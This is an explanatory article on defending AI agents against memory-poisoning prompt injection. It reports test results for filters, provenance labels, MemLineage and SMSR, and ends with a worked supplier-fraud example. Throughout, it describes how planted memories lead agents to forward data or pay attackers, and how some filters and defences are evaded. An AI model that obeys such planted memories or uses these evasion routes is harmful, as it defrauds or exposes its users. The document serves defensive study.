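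Developers can instead tell the model not to save memories from outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two such defences: instructions that an automated search had refined against attacks, and simpler instructions combined with markers around outside text. They then let the attack adapt to each defence. The table shows how often the models saved false memories meant to change their responses.

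| Model | No defence | Refined instructions | Refined instructions, adapted attack | Instructions and markers | Instructions and markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
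| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% (21.8% in the paper's text) | 68.2% | 56.4% |

Both defences worked almost perfectly on Claude and Gemini, but neither protected every model. The refined instructions had little downside, since the models still saved what users directly asked them to save.

Filters check for hostile text before the assistant processes it. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to stop prompt injection. Some attacks contained visible signs, such as a command to remember something, while others looked like ordinary facts or records of past tasks.

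| Filter | All attacks caught | Attacks with visible signs caught | Attacks without visible signs caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

Even PromptArmor's 1% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance. If one document in 1,000 were hostile, PromptArmor would raise about 15 false alarms for every attack it caught. Retraining three of the filters on memory attacks improved two only modestly and made the third, PromptArmor, slightly worse.

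More skilled attacks evade detection even more often. DataSentinel, another filter, missed 91.6% of the emails that Zhang and colleagues had trained a model to write. AgentDoG, which reviews everything an agent does during a task, missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on Claude Code.

A filter also has to check the text that contains the attack. Leong tested defences on nine open models, using the false compliance rule about forwarding emails. Two filters checked only the user's message and so missed the hostile document. Two others checked the document but let it through every time. One of these was trained on only 60 examples, and the other used a very small language model. Three frontier models correctly identified the same document as hostile.

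Saving less may be the simplest protection. False statements presented as ordinary facts got into memory in 8.3% of attacks on OpenClaw and 64.5% of those on Hermes, which has looser rules about what to save. The agents differ in other ways too, but Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits on what an agent may store. An agent with these limits will also save less of what its owner would have found useful.

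### While the note is in storage

The software, rather than the model, should label each note with its source, such as "email from an unknown sender", because a model can confuse the sources in its context. Later checks can use these labels, although the labels don't stop an attack themselves. The software must keep the labels when it merges notes, or they become useless. Dash and colleagues recommend recording sources and isolating outside content, but did not test either measure.

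Keeping each user's memory separate stops one person from poisoning a colleague's answers, which is what the attacker in MINJA did. However, the team then loses the benefit of shared experience unless someone reviews notes before sharing them. Separation also can't stop an attacker who emails every employee.

Expiry deletes a note after a set time unless the user confirms it. With a 30-day limit, a false number saved in March would be deleted before May, but so would a note that the user is vegetarian. Expiry fails if an attack succeeds within the 30 days, or if the software restarts the 30 days each time it rewrites the note.

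Version history keeps earlier copies of the memory so that an operator can see what changed and restore a clean copy. It does not prevent the memory from being corrupted, but it makes repairs faster. However, the old copies may contain personal information that the user thought they had deleted.

### When the software retrieves the note

A retrieval system can rank memories by trustworthiness as well as relevance. Sunil and colleagues designed a system that scores each memory by checking the agent's output, rerunning its code in isolation and looking for suspicious patterns. The score falls as the memory ages, and the system filters out memories with low scores.

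Lowering scores with age eventually removes old poisoned notes, but it gives newly planted ones an advantage over older true notes. For example, if scores halve every 60 days, a true note that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.64 after a month, so a false note saved that day with a score of 0.8 would outrank it. Sunil and colleagues also found it difficult to choose a cut-off, because a strict one could block every memory and a lenient one missed subtle attacks.

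A system can also check a memory against other evidence, such as the correct records that protected the hospital agent. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) tested a check modelled on an earlier defence, A-MemGuard. The system answers each question with and without the saved memories, and ignores the memories if the answers conflict. With 20 genuine memories and one false one, the attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials.

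However, the questions concerned a fictional company's policies, which the model could only have known from its memory. The same check would presumably reject true memories about anything new to the model, which are the memories most worth keeping.

The most drastic measure is to stop the agent from reading its saved memories. In Leong's experiment, this blocked the attack completely on eight of the nine models. But when he tried it on other models, three of them found the hostile document again and followed it instead, in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, simulated a similar block, which stopped all three attacks they tried but also all four harmless tasks.

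Leong had some success with a milder version, in which the agent could still read its memories but the software removed forwarding instructions and any email address the user had not just mentioned. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on three models, with 40 runs for each. An attacker could probably get around this by disguising the address, and the software would not have removed a false phone number.

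### Before the assistant acts

An assistant should use memories as information but never treat them as permission to act. For example, it should not upload a file just because a stored note records that the owner wants every exported file uploaded to a certain server.

Telling a model not to follow malicious instructions in its memory isn't enough. Leong gave the models rules against emailing addresses that the user had not supplied in the current session, and against obeying recalled instructions to send data elsewhere. The attack still succeeded every time on all seven models whose results were reliable enough to interpret.

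Software outside the model has to check consequential actions, such as payments, file transfers and password changes. It can pause each one and show a person the exact recipient, the amount and where those details came from. The approval is an independent check only if that person compares the details with something an attacker could not have supplied.

These checks slow the assistant down, and people may approve requests without reading them. They also miss harm that involves no action by the assistant. If the assistant tells a user that Larkfen Helpdesk is Tarnsby Bank's support line, the software has nothing to pause, because the user makes the call.

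### MemLineage: tracing a memory to its source

Ouyang and Hou designed MemLineage for cases where an agent rewrites hostile text in its own words. The agent's summary of a hostile email carries the agent's valid signature, so checking who wrote the summary reveals nothing wrong.

MemLineage signs every memory and records it in a log that exposes later tampering. It also records which earlier memories and documents were in the context when the agent wrote the new one. Each of these parents has a trust number, from 0 for trusted sources to 3 for outside content. A new memory $c$ gets

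$$t(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c)>\tau} t(p)$$

where $p$ is a parent, $w(p,c)$ estimates how much it influenced the new memory, and $\tau$ is a threshold. If a weekly summary draws on nine trusted notes and one outside email, and the email's influence exceeds the threshold, the whole summary gets the email's label.

A memory is guaranteed to be labeled untrusted if a chain of links leads to it from an untrusted source and every link's weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$. This holds however often the agent has rewritten the text. The software checks the labels before a consequential action and can block the action. The assistant may still use an untrusted memory to answer an ordinary question.

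This guarantee covers only the labels, so a correctly labelled memory can still be false. It assumes that the software labelled the original source correctly, recorded every link and estimated each link's weight well enough. It also assumes that the attacker has not taken over the computer or stolen the signing keys.

The weakest part of MemLineage is how it weights the links between memories. The simplest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1, which catches all the recorded links but marks too many memories as untrusted. A language model can judge influence more selectively, but may miss it after several rewrites. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before, the fifth has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage would ignore that link and, by default, treat the final memory as trusted. A stricter setting refuses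 consequential actions based on memories with no recorded parent, but it also blocks sending an email based on a reminder the user saved.

In a scripted test, all three attacks succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three without blocking harmless tasks. Tests with live models were small. GPT-5.3-codex attempted the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. In six banking tasks with an agent set up to be easy to fool, the attack succeeded six times without MemLineage and never with it. One version of MemLineage replaced the attacker's payment details with those from a trusted bill. With that version, the agent completed four of the six original tasks, compared with two without a defence.

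Signing and checking memories takes less than a millisecond, so speed is no obstacle. *MutMem* (2026), a later design for signed memory, already treats signatures and lineage records as established techniques.

### SMSR: a limit on a few false memories

Sharma's system, SMSR, protects against two kinds of attacker, one of which breaks into the database and inserts memories directly. SMSR signs each legitimate memory with a secret key and ignores any memory without a valid signature. This cut the success rate of these attacks from 93–100% to zero. An attacker without the key has at most a $2^{-256}$ chance of forging a signature.

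The other attacker uses the system normally and gets the agent to save a false memory, which the agent then signs. For this case, SMSR collects the $m$ most relevant memories and answers the question several times, each time using a different random sample of $k$ of them. Another language model, the judge, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and SMSR returns an answer with the most common label.

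If $t$ of the $m$ memories are false, a sample contains none of them with probability

$$q = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

With $n$ answers, the chance that false memories reach more than half of the samples is

$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil n/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{i}(1-q)^i q^{\,n-i}$$

for an odd $n$. The guarantee is that the attack succeeds with a probability of at most $\delta$, even if every sample that contains a false memory produces a malicious answer.

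Suppose a system generates five answers, each using five memories sampled from a set of 20 that includes one false memory. Each sample has a 25% chance of including the false memory, and the chance that at least three samples include it is 10.4%. That chance limits how often the attack can succeed. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The limit rises to 40.2% with two false memories and 68.4% with three. It also rises when there are fewer memories to choose from, reaching 41.5% with one false memory among 11.

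The guarantee assumes that no more than $t$ of the retrieved memories are false, so the operator has to limit how many memories one attacker can add. It also assumes that the judge recognises malicious answers. To check a bank's new phone number, the judge would need a reliable record to compare it with, and the assistant could then use that record directly.

The proof also assumes that malicious answers need more than half of the votes to win, but SMSR chooses the most common of three labels. With seven answers, three malicious ones would win if two were correct and two were neither correct nor malicious. The stated limit holds only if the software requires a true majority.

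SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one. In the test with ten genuine memories, it reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. The loss could be greater in a personal assistant, because random sampling is as likely to leave out a true note as a false one. If only one of 20 memories records the user's nut allergy, that memory has the same 10.4% chance of appearing in most of the samples. SMSR therefore suits a company's shared knowledge better than one person's preferences, because several of the company's memories may support the same answer.

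### What OWASP, MITRE and vendors recommend

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for AI agents includes memory and context poisoning as ASI06. OWASP recommends scanning memories before saving them, keeping users' memories separate, recording sources, expiring unverified entries and keeping copies for rollback. It also warns against automatically feeding an agent's own output back into trusted memory, the problem MemLineage addresses. An older OWASP list covers poisoned search databases under LLM08, and Sharma places SMSR in that category.

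MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) defines persistence as keeping access to a system through interruptions such as restarts and changed passwords. A planted memory persists in a similar way, because it remains after the user closes the chat. The catalogue's suggested safeguards include validating changes to memory, checking stored memories before reuse and having a person approve an agent's actions.

The main assistants have simpler protections, most of which help users notice and delete bad memories. For example, Copilot asks questions before saving a memory, and Claude organizes memories into topics that users can read. A company that lets an agent make payments should add its own checks outside the assistant.

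### A supplier's new bank details

Suppose a small firm buys paper from Brackwell Paper, a fictional supplier. The firm's agent reads the inbox and prepares payments. It receives an email from a criminal posing as Brackwell, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number.

A filter will probably let the email through, because it contains no strange command and real suppliers do change banks. PromptArmor, the best filter in the tests by Dash and colleagues, caught only 42.5% of attacks without visible signs. Asking the firm's bookkeeper to confirm the new note may not help, since the change looks plausible.

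Blocking all memory writes from emails would keep the number out of memory, but the email would still be in the inbox, and the agent might find it when searching for Brackwell's bank details. Leong's models got around a block on memory in the same way.

If the agent does save the number, a provenance label will show that it came from an email. Expiry is unlikely to help, because the next invoice may be due within days. At retrieval, the software may detect that the new number conflicts with the account on three years of invoices. That is a good reason to ask someone instead of defaulting to the more common number, because a genuine change of bank would also conflict with every old invoice.

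The check before payment is the one that reliably stops the fraud. The firm requires account numbers to come from its approved supplier record, which neither an email nor a memory can change. When the agent proposes a payment to the new account, the software blocks it. The bookkeeper then calls Brackwell on the phone number already in the supplier record, not the one in the email, and learns that its account hasn't changed.

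MemLineage can enforce a similar rule, because it lets an operator specify which sources may authorise each detail of a payment. But the rule fails if an employee copies the new number from the agent's summary into the approved record. The false number would then come from a trusted source and pass every later check.

### Cleaning up after a false memory

If the firm finds the false account number after the agent has saved it, it should first pause the agent's payments and scheduled tasks. It should also keep a copy of the false note and its history, because deleting them immediately could destroy evidence of where the number came from.

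The firm should next find the source of the note. A provenance label may identify the email. Without one, the firm can check when the note first appeared and what the agent read shortly before. It should then remove both the note and the email from everywhere the agent can search. If the email stays in the inbox, the agent could save the same note again at its next scheduled check.

The number may also have reached other memories. The agent might have included it in a weekly summary, used that summary to update a list of suppliers, and saved the list as a separate note. With a system such as MemLineage, an administrator can follow the recorded links from the email to each of these memories. The administrator should also search for the account number and the supplier's name, in case the software missed a link. A search for the number alone would miss a note that said only "use Brackwell's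 new account".

Rebuilding a contaminated summary from clean sources is safer than asking the agent to correct it, because the agent may keep other claims from the same email. If too many notes are affected, the firm can restore a copy of the memory from before the email arrived and add back the later notes it trusts. SMSR also lets an operator change the signing key, but this invalidates every memory signed with the old one.

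In MemLineage, deleting a memory adds a signed record of the deletion and leaves the original log entry in place, so an attacker cannot quietly erase the evidence. The administrator still has to deal with any memories the agent derived from the deleted one.

Afterwards, the firm should start a new session and ask the agent how to pay Brackwell, using several wordings. It should also review the payments, emails and documents the agent produced while it held the false note. Deleting the memory won't recall a payment, correct a document a colleague has already downloaded, or remove the number from another assistant that imported the notes.
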